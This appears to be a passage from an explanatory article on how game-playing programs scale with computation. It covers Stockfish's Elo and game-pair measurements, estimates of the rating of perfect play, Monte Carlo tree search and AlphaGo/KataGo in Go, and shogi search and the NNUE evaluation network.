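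Elo only predicts scores, so it is a poor measure of how much a program's moves have improved. A better player who mostly draws will score little more than half, as Elo correctly predicts. One reply in *Doubling of time control* called Komodo's results evidence of a fundamental flaw in the Elo model, because a program with an hour to think obviously chooses better moves than one with a second, but better moves need not produce many more wins.

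Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting from unbalanced openings, in which one side has a clear advantage that may or may not be enough to win. A small mistake is then more likely to change the result. Each version plays every opening once as White and once as Black, which cancels the advantage.

The Stockfish project compared versions 17 and 14 with both kinds of opening, playing 71,680 games in each match. The short games allowed 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the long games allowed six times as much.

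| Games | Openings | Elo gap | Game-pair measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | Unbalanced | 165 | 185 |
| Short | Balanced | 108 | 155 |
| Long | Unbalanced | 164 | 221 |
| Long | Balanced | 72 | 205 |

In the long games, changing the openings more than halves the Elo gap between the same two programs. The game-pair measure in the last column hardly changes. It treats the two games from each opening as a unit and ignores pairs in which each side scores one point, whether through two draws or one win each. The formula is

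measure = 100 × log10((2 × P2 + P1.5) / (2 × P0 + P0.5))

where P2 is the number of pairs from which the newer version took both points, P1.5 the number from which it took one and a half, and so on. In the long games from balanced openings, version 17 took two points from 1,196 pairs and one and a half from 12,279. It scored only half a point in 131 pairs and never lost both games. The ratio is (2,392 + 12,279) / 131 = 112, and 100 times its logarithm is 205. The scale differs from Elo, since 100 points here correspond to a tenfold ratio.

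Version 17's advantage over version 14 shrinks from 108 to 72 in longer games when measured by ordinary Elo from balanced openings, but grows from 155 to 205 when measured by game pairs. With more time, both versions make fewer losing mistakes. Version 14 lost 30% fewer pairs, and version 17 lost 79% fewer. Fewer pairs therefore had a winner, but version 17 won a larger share of those that did.

Rating gaps also shrink at longer time controls on lists that use balanced openings. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 is 521 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8 at the shortest time control, but only about 350 ahead at the two longer ones.

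The Stockfish project also gave version 14 four and eight times as much time against the same opponent, version 17. The value of each doubling to version 14 is the amount by which version 17's lead shrinks. In the table, version 17 had 10 seconds per game in the first two rows and 60 in the last two, plus the usual increment per move.

| Version 14's time per game | Elo per doubling, balanced openings | Game-pair points per doubling, balanced | Game-pair points per doubling, unbalanced |
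| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 40 seconds | 49 | 66 | 72 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 61 | 57 |
| 60 to 240 seconds | 26 | 52 | 61 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 53 | 48 |

The Elo gain from a doubling with balanced openings falls by three quarters from the top row to the bottom. Measured by game pairs, the gain falls by a fifth with balanced openings and a third with unbalanced ones. Most of the apparent decline over this range comes from draws. The rest still appears when measured by pairs, although a logarithm of game pairs is no more natural a unit of chess skill than Elo.

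### Equivalent time odds

The choice of scale doesn't matter when two programs score equally, because a score of 50% means a difference of zero in both Elo and game pairs. Extra draws bring the score closer to 50% without changing which program is ahead. Testers can therefore give the weaker program more time until the match is level. The factor by which they multiply its time is called the *equivalent time odds*.

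In the short games from unbalanced openings, version 14 trailed version 17 by 42 Elo when it had four times as much time, trailed by 7 with six times as much, and led by 18 with eight times as much. The two versions were therefore about equal when version 14 had six times as much time. In the release announcement for version 17, Stockfish's developers told users of version 14 that by upgrading they could analyse at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

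In the long games, the project puts the factor at 16, a short extrapolation from its published matches, which stop at a factor of eight. At that factor, version 17 still led by 50 game-pair points from unbalanced openings. The doubling from four to eight had reduced the lead by 48 points, so one more doubling should make the match about level. Balanced openings gave almost the same numbers, which supports the extrapolation.

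A larger factor can mean that the newer program uses long games better, or that extra time helps the older one less. Both seem to have happened here. Version 17's lead grew from 185 points to 221, and version 14 gained less from a doubling of time. Even if the lead had stayed at 185, version 14 would have needed about ten times as much time to catch up in the long games.

### Tuning for particular speeds

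A reader commenting on the Stockfish 8 experiment asked whether such strong diminishing returns are fundamental to chess or whether programmers mostly optimise for smaller searches. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* answers that programmers have reasons to optimise for both large and small searches. Major competitions use games of several minutes to 90 minutes, but developers need thousands of games to test each code change, so they mostly play very fast ones. Hardly anyone optimises for searches smaller than those in the fast games.

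The steep left end of the curves may partly reflect this neglect. *Experiments* reports matches at equal nominal depth between Stockfish 8 and the older program ProDeo. ProDeo scored 92% when both searched four plies, but only 44% at ten plies and 30% at twelve. Stockfish's pruning removes so much at low depths that little is left. (The comparison flatters ProDeo, because Stockfish probably used far fewer nodes to reach the same nominal depth.)

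The very large gains from doubling a search of a few thousand nodes depend partly on pruning rules meant for bigger searches. In self-play, Stockfish 9 gained only about 20 Elo each from its second and third plies, but 254 from its ninth. From the starting position, it needs about 6,500 nodes to reach depth 8 and 13,000 to reach depth 9, so the ninth ply takes one doubling. Stockfish 8 gained 200 to 335 Elo per doubling in the same range of nodes. ProDeo, which prunes less, gained most from its second ply and much less from its ninth.

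Tuning could also explain why programs gain different amounts from the same doubling of nodes. Going from 2 to 4 million nodes added 79 Elo for Houdini 3 but only 28 for Stockfish 8. However, Stockfish 8 is a later and stronger program, so it may gain less because it draws more games and has fewer mistakes left to correct.

Individual programs seem to suit different time limits. In *STS and the scaling of Houdini and Stockfish*, Laskos tested Houdini 4 and a Stockfish version of the same period on 1,400 positions. Houdini led by 1,226 to 1,203 at one second per position, and Stockfish led by 1,355 to 1,351 at three minutes. A four-point lead is too small to show that Stockfish had overtaken Houdini, but Houdini's advantage had disappeared.

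Tuning for fast games is a weak explanation for why each doubling gains less in long games. The equivalent time odds between Stockfish 14 and 17 rise from 6 to 16 as games get longer, whereas they should fall if developers had improved the engine mainly for fast games. The developers also judge changes in longer games. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), they accepted a slightly slower neural network in August 2026 because its better evaluation won at very long time controls.

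### How close the play is to perfect

The gains from more computation must eventually shrink, because a program that already plays perfectly can't improve. In the Stockfish matches, mistakes became rare as thinking time increased. In one-minute games from balanced openings, version 14 lost 38% of the game pairs to version 17. With eight times as much time, it lost 6%, won 2% and split the rest.

But a program that gains little from a doubling may still be well short of perfect play. With eight minutes per game, Stockfish 14 gains only about 12 Elo from a doubling, yet it loses three game pairs for every one it wins against Stockfish 17, which has an eighth of the time. More search hardly helps Stockfish 14 avoid mistakes that a better program can exploit. Later versions have kept improving, and Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against Stockfish 18.

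Blass invented a game to show that extra time can be no help even when nobody plays well. The players make 20 chess moves each, and the winner depends on whether the number of possible 50-ply continuations from the final position is even or odd. If calculating the answer takes 24 hours, a program with two hours has no advantage over a program with one. Chess differs because a deeper search usually improves the evaluation, but a program's evaluation function can misjudge some positions in ways that a few more doublings don't fix. In the board game Hex, weak programs stop gaining from extra search while still far from perfect play.

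### Estimating the rating of perfect play

Programmers have extended the measured curves to estimate how much room for improvement is left, with mixed results. Regan recounts that in 1990 the designers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies with long extensions would reach a rating of 3,400. Around the same time, Hans Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not reach world-championship level in any foreseeable time. Regan places Deep Blue's actual strength between the two predictions.

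Laskos used Houdini's results to estimate the rating of perfect play. In a later post in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, he gives the curve that he fitted to the gains:

Elo gained from the nth doubling = 323.4 / (0.0602 × n^1.592 + 1)

Here n counts doublings from 2,000 nodes per move. The formula gives 305 Elo for the first doubling and 87 for the eleventh, close to the measured 303 and 79. Laskos assumed that n = 16 corresponded to Houdini's rating of 3,170 on CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. Adding up the gains from there to infinity gave about 1,700 Elo, for an estimated rating of roughly 4,870 for perfect play.

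All 1,700 points are extrapolated, because the sum starts five doublings beyond Houdini's last match. The sum also converges so slowly that half of the points come only after 38 more doublings, or about 275 billion times as much computation. About 480 points come from searches with more nodes than the estimated 10^47 possible positions in chess. A program with that much computation could in principle have solved the game already, so the formula can't be right for searches that large.

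Komodo's results suggest other limits on the total Elo gain. In a reply to fastgm, Ajedrecista fitted an S-shaped curve to the accumulated gains, which had reached 766 Elo after eight doublings. He first let the score of the longest searches against the 10-second version approach 100%, which puts no limit on the Elo gain, and the curve overshot the last result by 195 Elo. The fit improved a lot when he lowered the maximum score to 99.3%, an average of what the eight results implied. This maximum corresponds to 863 Elo, only 97 more than Komodo had already gained. If each doubling instead gains 86% as much as the one before, which matches every measured gain to within about 14 Elo, all further doublings together would add about 320 Elo. The results are not enough to choose between these two limits.

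Regan argues for a rating ceiling without relying on a curve. If a program rated R can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, it scores at least d/2, which limits how far above R any opponent's rating can be. If the program could draw one game in 50, it would score 1%, and even a perfect opponent could be at most about 800 Elo stronger. If it could draw 80% of its games, the limit would be 70 Elo. Regan thinks the ceiling may be close in chess but higher in Go.

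Finding d is difficult. Stockfish draws most of its games against other programs, but they share many of its weaknesses, and a perfect opponent could steer toward positions that Stockfish misjudges. Regan notes that a program might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random to keep an opponent from exploiting predictable mistakes.

A third method compares ratings with the average size of players' mistakes. One straight-line fit to results for players rated 2,200 to 2,700 gives a rating of 3,571 for a player who makes no mistakes. This estimate extends the line almost 900 points beyond the strongest players in the data. It also relies on 13-ply searches by the program Rybka 3 to identify mistakes, and today's programs play much better than Rybka 3 did at that depth.

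In ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Frederic Friedel puts the ceiling at roughly 4,000 on the human scale, because a program that almost never loses to people can't gain another 1,000 Elo against them from 1,000 times more computing power. Stockfish's FAQ mentions that some lists already had Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000. But the later version 18 is at 3,665 or below on the Computer Chess Index. The lists use different opponents, openings and reference points. To connect them to human ratings, a person would have to play Stockfish long enough to get at least a few wins and draws.

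In *Doubling of time control*, a 2017 discussion with duncan, Laskos expected Komodo to stop gaining from extra time at a CCRL rating of 3,700 to 3,800. By November 2020, Stockfish 12 had reached about 3,700 in fast games on eight processors and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games. Laskos then withdrew his general estimates of a limit, because the answer depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws. Even perfect players could have very different ratings. One that set traps for imperfect opponents could keep winning and reach an extremely high rating. Another that used a complete table of positions to pick any move that preserved the theoretical result would never lose from a drawn starting position, but it might win so rarely that many imperfect programs would have higher ratings.

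## Go: search guided by sampling and neural networks

Alpha-beta search took chess programs to world-championship level but left Go programs weak. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) attribute this weakness to Go's very high branching factor and to the fact that nobody had a good evaluation function for it.

Go has about 250 legal moves per position, so each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search by about 16 (the square root of 250), even with perfect move ordering. A search that scores a billion final positions can therefore reach 7.5 plies, compared with 11.6 in chess. Many fights in Go last longer than that. In a ladder, for example, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, sometimes across the whole board.

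A chess program that has to stop searching early can at least count the pieces to estimate who is ahead. In Go, the stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether they will survive and how much territory they will surround. Working this out often requires searching further.

GNU Go, a program built on hand-written rules, reached about 10 kyu, according to *Learning to Play*. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, so GNU Go played at a middling amateur level.

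### Judging a position by playing it out

A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can judge an unfinished position by playing random moves to the end of the game many times and recording who wins. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 such *playouts*, the position scores 0.60 for Black. The side with the safer stones and more territory tends to win more often even when both sides play badly. Ramanujan and colleagues call it somewhat counter-intuitive that games between two terrible players contain any useful information.

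Simple averaging has an obvious flaw, because it gives the opponent's worst replies as much weight as the best one. In the earlier nine-position example, it would choose move B instead of A. *Monte Carlo tree search* corrects this by building a tree and sending more and more of its playouts through the better replies. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising moves for each side until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
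2. **Expansion.** It adds this position to the tree.
3. **Playout.** It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the averages of all the positions it passed through on the way down.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006. In each position, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

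Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours neglected moves, because it is large when n(a) is small. The program tries every move once before it repeats any. When the opponent is to move, it applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

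Suppose a position has had 100 visits, divided among three moves. Ramanujan and colleagues used c = 0.4 in their chess experiments, and with that value the rule gives:

| Move | Visits | Wins | Average | Bonus for neglect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 33 | 0.550 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.500 | 0.157 | 0.657 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.271 | 0.671 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst average, because ten visits are too few to rule it out. If the playout is a loss, C's total drops to 0.623 and the program goes back to A. If it is a win, C's total rises to 0.714 and C gets another visit. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, since a high average from a handful of visits may be luck.

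The averages gradually approach the minimax value. Suppose Black has two replies to a White move, and White wins 80% of the playouts after one and 30% after the other. With equal visits, White's move averages 55%. Once 95% of the visits go through Black's better reply, the average is 32.5%, close to the 30% that minimax would give.

### Why programmers count playouts instead of plies

Monte Carlo tree search never completes a depth, so it cannot report one as an alpha-beta program can. It may follow one line for 20 plies while visiting an alternative move only once, so the length of its longest or average line is a poor measure of how thoroughly it has searched. Programmers therefore count playouts, also called simulations or visits, each of which normally adds one position to the tree.

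The number of playouts or visits still doesn't measure computing time. A playout takes longer if the program chooses the moves in it more carefully, and a visit takes longer with a large neural network than with a small one.

### Where the early programs stopped gaining

Monte Carlo programs improved from GNU Go's level to 2 or 3 dan within a few years. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) measured how much they gained from computation by playing the program MoGo against a copy with twice as many simulations. The table converts the scores to Elo.

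| Simulations per move | Score of the doubled side, 9×9 board | Elo gain | Score of the doubled side, 19×19 board | Elo gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 v 2,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 v 8,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 v 32,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 v 512,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

On the full board, the gain from a doubling fell from 392 Elo to 60. Draws explain part of a similar decline in chess but not the decline in Go, because White's compensation for moving second normally includes half a point, which prevents draws.

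MoGo was also far from perfect play. Fuego, another strong program of the time, likewise gained less from each successive doubling of its thinking time, and a curve fitted to its results flattened out well below expert strength.

Bourki and colleagues mainly blame the playouts. The random error in a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 playouts and 0.16 with 100,000. But more playouts don't correct a systematic error in how random play scores a position. The tree can correct that error only as far down as it reaches.

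Random simulations can misjudge capturing races, in which two neighbouring groups each try to capture the other first, because the result depends on exact counting and random moves are played without it. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on two races that a beginner can solve. In one, Black had to play in the race at once, and MoGo did so in only 32% of runs with 1,000 simulations. In the other, Black had already won the race and needed to play elsewhere. MoGo did so in every run with 1,000 simulations but in only 58% of runs with 30,000.

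They then added a special solver for capturing races. This raised the 32% to 79%, but no version with the solver won more than half its games against the ordinary MoGo. The solver could work out who would win a race but not how the race affected the rest of the board.

Other programs had similar weaknesses. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on positions with two safe groups and on *seki*, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. A few of the best programs could handle most of these positions in their playouts, but the tree search had difficulty solving them.

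Improving the playouts could therefore help even where running more of them did not. *MoGo*, by Gelly, Wang and colleagues, looks at the eight points around the last move and, if any of them matches a known local pattern, plays there instead of choosing among all legal moves. During 2006, refinements of this kind raised MoGo's score against GNU Go from 46.9% to 81% at a constant 70,000 simulations per move, a gain of about 270 Elo. Progress on the full board still stalled at around 4 or 5 dan, despite much effort.

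### Search traps in chess

Ramanujan and colleagues investigated why Monte Carlo tree search did badly in chess and found that the method isn't weak in general. They first removed all chess knowledge from both minimax and UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, so that minimax also had to score unfinished positions with a random playout. With about the same number of nodes, UCT scored 94% against 4-ply minimax and 96% against 6-ply.

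They then gave both methods the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. With 1,000 evaluations, UCT now scored 96.5% against the version with 10,000 random playouts. But even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a 2-ply minimax search. It should have done much better if the only problem had been the lack of a good evaluation function, so the researchers concluded that chess itself was probably a larger part of the problem.

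Chess is full of *search traps*, in which a player makes a move that gives the opponent a short forced win. Suppose White can take a queen, but Black then has a check that forces mate on the next Black move. With 35 legal moves each time, random play finds both of Black's moves on average once in 1,225 playouts. In nearly all the others, White has an extra queen, so the capture looks excellent. A 4-ply alpha-beta search always finds the mate, and with good move ordering it needs to examine only about 2,500 final positions.

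Once sampling does find the refutation, averaging slows the correction. Suppose White's move has 10,000 visits and an average of 0.60, while the best alternative averages 0.50. The program now discovers a reply that leaves White with 0.10. Even if every further visit goes to that reply, the average needs 2,500 more visits to fall to 0.50. Minimax would lower the score immediately. In artificial game trees with a hidden winning line, Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves.

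Such traps were common even in games between grandmasters. The researchers also looked for *soft traps*, in which a player loses a large advantage rather than the game. Of 50 complete grandmaster games, 52% had at least one position where a 2-ply and an 8-ply search strongly disagreed about the value of the best move.

In an earlier paper (2010), the same three researchers described such early losses as unlikely in Go. The rules make this plausible. Go has no checkmate, and the players decide the result by counting at the end, so an opening mistake can't lose the game by force within a few plies. A player who loses one group often still has time to gain something elsewhere. But Go does have soft traps, as MoGo's trouble with capturing races shows, and losing a large group can decide the game.

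Monte Carlo tree search can work in chess despite traps. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, uses a form of it in which a neural network guides the choice of moves and scores positions.

### Policy and value networks

AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professional Go players, added two neural networks to the tree search. The *policy network* assigns each legal move in a position a probability of being the right one. This cuts the breadth of the search, since most of the 250 moves get almost no visits. The *value network* estimates who will win, which cuts the depth, because the program no longer has to rely on random games played to the end. Early versions averaged this estimate with the result of a fast playout. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

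Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the playouts entirely. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities and the value. The value runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program backs up that number in place of a playout result. It selects the move with the highest value of

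Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where P(a) is the move's probability from the policy network, N is now the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Go programmers call this rule PUCT. It multiplies the bonus for neglected moves by P(a), so a move that the network considers hopeless gets almost no bonus.

Under the older rule, every one of 250 moves gets a visit within the first 250 visits. The newer rule can delay a first visit much longer. Suppose that c = 1, that the network gives the favourite a probability of 50% and another move 0.1%, and that the favourite has a value of +0.10 and takes nearly all the visits. An untried move starts with Q = 0, so the unlikely move gets its first visit only after about 11,000 others.

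This is another form of selective pruning, with the same risk of missing a good move. AlphaGo Zero never excludes a legal move, but its search may run out of time before trying an excellent move to which the network assigned a very low probability.

AlphaGo Zero trained its network on games against itself, beginning with random play. In every position of these games, it ran 1,600 simulations. It then adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the shares of visits in the search, and its value came closer to the eventual result of the game. The search usually picks better moves than the network alone, so each round gives the network something to learn, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. (AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and shogi.)

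Each position takes far more computation this way. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to run 1,600 simulations on four of Google's specialised chips, or about 4,000 per second. Deep Blue examined some 30,000 times as many chess positions per second.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver and colleagues rated several versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds per move. One player used AlphaGo Zero's network without search and always played the move the network rated most probable.

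| Player | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60–0 online against top professionals in 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |

Search added 2,130 Elo. At 4,000 simulations per second, five seconds allow 20,000 simulations. Starting from one, that is about 14 doublings, so each doubling added about 150 Elo on average. This average is rough because the final version used a larger network and may have searched more slowly.

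A direct match could not measure a gap of 2,130 Elo, since the weaker side would win about one game in 200,000, so the estimate depends on the chain of programs in between. One link can be checked against a separate 100-game match with two hours per player. The 327 points between Zero and Master predict a score of 87% for Zero, and it scored 89%.

The search uses the network in every new position, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so it would be wrong to credit these 2,130 points to search and the other 3,055 to knowledge. In an experiment with the same search and the same training games, Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaGo Lee's network design with a more modern one, and the complete program gained over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

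### What a doubling of visits gains now

Most current measurements come from KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way. Wu reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. Volunteers have since supplied more than 100 million training games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of a 40-block KataGo network (a block is a group of layers) at different numbers of visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) adds a larger search with the same network, an 18-block KataGo network from December 2023, and a smaller-scale experiment with a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. The ratings are on the scale of goratings.org, which ranks human players. The highest rating any person had reached there by May 2024 was 3,877.

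| Network | Visits per move | Estimated rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 8 | 3,063 |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 512 | 4,500 |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 4,096 | 5,124 |
| KataGo, 18 blocks | 64 | 3,951 |
| Experimental transformer | 32,768 | 3,863 |
| Experimental transformer | 65,536 | 3,974 |

The 40-block network gains 108 Elo per doubling of visits up to 8 visits, 240 from 8 to 512, and 208 from 512 to 4,096. The first figure may be low because a search of at most eight visits rarely changes the network's first choice. The difference between 240 and 208 could come from combining two separate rating calculations.

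Differences between rows are more reliable than the human ratings. To place KataGo on the human scale, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* starts from another program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. It assumes that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player, and then connects the two programs through several more steps. An error at any step shifts all the ratings. The transformer provides a small check. With an estimated rating of 3,848 in a faster, slightly weaker setup, it won two of three games against professionals. (A rating above every human's refers to ordinary games, because some strange strategies still beat these programs.)

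Other measurements give similar gains. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports about 200 Elo for a doubling with that program's final network. *Modeling Elo ratings for KataGo 18b and 28b networks* (2024) fits a formula to games with roughly 4 to 512 visits per move, and its coefficients work out to 181 Elo per doubling for an 18-block network and 187 for an early 28-block one. The formula assumes that every doubling gains the same amount, so it can't show whether the gains shrink as visits increase. KataGo's training site, as of November 2026, puts the gain from doubling speed at roughly 150 to 250 Elo.

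These gains are much larger than those of top chess programs in games from balanced openings. Go has no draws to compress the ratings, and its best programs are probably further from perfect play. MoGo gained only 60 Elo from doubling 256,000 simulations, while far stronger programs gain around 200 from doubling a few hundred, so MoGo's shrinking gains were due to the limits of its playouts rather than those of the game.

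Even a program with a neural network may gain less from each doubling of visits when its searches are already very large. The experimental transformer gained 111 Elo from its last doubling, although it was more than 1,000 points weaker than the 40-block network with 4,096 visits. It needed about 1,000 times as many visits as the 18-block network to play about as well (65,536 against 64).

Comparisons at equal visits favor large networks, which take longer per visit. A preliminary version of KataGo's 28-block network needed 332 visits to match the strength of the 18-block network at 512, but both took 5.1 seconds on the laptop used for the test, so the larger network had no advantage at equal time. When KataGo's developers released the 28-block series in May 2024, they expected it to be stronger at equal time as well.

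KataGo adopted transformers for its main training run in August 2026, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than the earlier models. By November, the highest-rated network was the transformer kata1-tf3-b11c768-s12382M-d6533M. The search has improved too, though by less. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector credits that version's search changes with about 75 Elo using the same network. In 2022, version 1.11.0 replaced the search tree with a graph to handle transpositions, so different move orders can lead to the same node.

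## Shogi: a game with large trees and few draws

A shogi player can *drop* a captured piece on almost any empty square instead of making an ordinary move, so all 40 pieces stay in the game until it ends. Drops are the main reason shogi's branching factor, about 80, is more than twice that of chess.

With perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work of alpha-beta search in shogi by about 9 (the square root of 80). A search that scores a billion leaf positions reaches 9.5 plies, compared with 7.5 in Go and 11.6 in chess. Shogi programs also can't use tables like those that solve chess endings with up to seven pieces, because a shogi game never has so few pieces.

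Shogi positions stay sharp to the end, and one wrong reply late in the game can lose a won position. An attacker with several captured pieces in hand can drop them one after another next to the enemy king, giving check each time, and a defender who is far ahead in material still loses if the attacker mates first.

Draws are rare for much the same reason. Many chess games end in a draw because exchanges leave neither side with enough pieces to win, while exchanges in shogi give both players more pieces to attack with. Shogi players usually draw only if they keep repeating a position or if both kings escape into the opposing camp, where they are hard to mate. In Lishogi's *葵杯*, an online amateur tournament, 1% of the 258 games were draws.

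### Searching likely moves further

In 2002, Yoshimasa Tsuruoka and colleagues proposed measuring search depth by the probability of a line instead of its length. They sorted moves into categories, such as recaptures and checks, and used professional game records to count how often players chose a move from each category when one was available. Their program multiplies these probabilities along each line and stops searching the line when the product falls below a threshold.

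Suppose players choose a certain kind of recapture 60% of the time and a certain kind of retreat 1% of the time, and the threshold is 0.1%. A line of only 60% moves continues for 13 plies, because 0.6^13 is 0.13% and one more move would take it below the threshold. If the line starts with the retreat, it ends after five plies. To search further, the program lowers the threshold and starts again. If an unlikely move scores better than the best move so far, the program searches it again more deeply, much as chess programs do with late move reductions.

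Tsuruoka's program, Gekisashi, won the World Computer Shogi Championship that year. The method still prunes selectively, and it is slow to find good moves of a kind that professionals seldom play.

Kunihito Hoki's Bonanza won the same championship in 2006 with a broader search. It considered all legal moves, as chess programs did, and used an evaluation function learned from game records. For each position in the records, the learning program used a shallow search to score the expert's move and the alternatives. It then adjusted the evaluation weights so that the expert's move would score highest more often. This method avoids setting thousands of weights by hand, but it relies on the experts having usually chosen well.

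Bonanza's evaluation function had a weight for each combination of a king and two other pieces on particular squares, and added up the weights of all the combinations in the position. Nasu (2018) writes in *EUNN* that most top shogi programs adopted this kind of evaluation after Hoki released Bonanza's source code in 2009. It was fast despite its huge number of weights because, after a move, the program only had to subtract the weights that involved the piece's old square and add those for its new one.

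### The efficiently updatable neural network

A sum of weights adds the same amount to the score whenever a given arrangement of pieces appears, though the arrangement may be useful in one situation and useless in another. A neural network can represent such differences, but the large networks that had succeeded in Go took too long to compute on an ordinary processor. Most shogi programs that used them ran on graphics processors, which evaluate positions in batches. Batching suits alpha-beta search poorly, because the program often needs one position's score before it can choose the next position to examine.

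Yu Nasu designed a network that evaluates one position at a time on an ordinary processor, about as fast as Bonanza's kind of evaluation. He called it an efficiently updatable neural network, and programmers now abbreviate this to NNUE. Almost all of its weights are in the first layer:

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125,388 | 256 | 32,099,328 |
| 2 | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
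| 3 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 32 |

Each input to the first layer stands for a statement like "my king is on this square and there is an enemy rook on that one", and is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. There are 81 squares for the king and 1,548 possibilities for the other piece, including pieces in hand, which gives 125,388 inputs. The program computes the first layer twice with the same weights, once from each player's point of view, and passes both sets of 256 results to the second layer.

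Only 38 inputs from each point of view are 1, one for every piece other than the kings. All the others are 0 and contribute nothing. The first layer's result is therefore a sum of 38 columns of weights, each with 256 numbers, plus a constant. After a move, the program updates this sum instead of computing it again:

new sum = old sum − columns for inputs that changed from 1 to 0 + columns for inputs that changed from 0 to 1

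If a rook moves to an empty square, the program subtracts one column from each player's sum and adds another. This takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 additions and subtractions, compared with 19,456 additions to build both sums from scratch. A capture changes two pieces, so it takes twice as many operations as the rook move. A king move changes every input from that player's point of view, so the program has to rebuild that player's sum, but the other player's sum doesn't depend on the king that moved.

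The later layers combine these results in ways that a simple sum can't, and the program has to recompute these layers for every position. They have only 17,440 weights, which Nasu stored as small integers so that the processor could multiply many of them with each instruction.

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Hoki's king-based tables inspired Nasu's design. The design fitted easily into chess programs because shogi programmers had already borrowed their search from chess. YaneuraOu, which uses a shogi adaptation of Stockfish's search according to the wiki's *YaneuraOu* page, won the 2019 shogi championship with Nasu's type of evaluation. That year, the shogi programmer Hisayori Noda, also known as Nodchip, put such a network into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, YaneuraOu's author, Motohiro Isozaki, had predicted that this could make Stockfish about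 100 points stronger, which seemed unbelievable. Stockfish 12, the first official version with a network, was 174 to 217 Elo stronger than version 11 in very fast games, depending on the openings, but it also had other improvements.

In August 2023, Stockfish's developers measured the value of the updating by making the program recompute the first layer for every position. Its speed fell by 46%, from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million, and it lost about 68 Elo in one-minute games from unbalanced openings. It still gave each position the same score, so the whole loss came from searching fewer positions. That loss is equivalent to about 76 Elo per doubling of speed.

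### AlphaZero against Stockfish and Elmo

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. It kept the Monte Carlo tree search and the single network that suggests moves and scores positions. Because chess and shogi allow draws, the network predicted the expected result instead of the probability of winning.

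Separate copies of AlphaZero learned chess and shogi from only the rules. The chess copy played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and the shogi copy played 24 million in twelve. Each used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games. At one second per move, the chess copy overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the shogi copy overtook Elmo after less than two. Elmo had won the 2017 computer shogi championship with an alpha-beta search.

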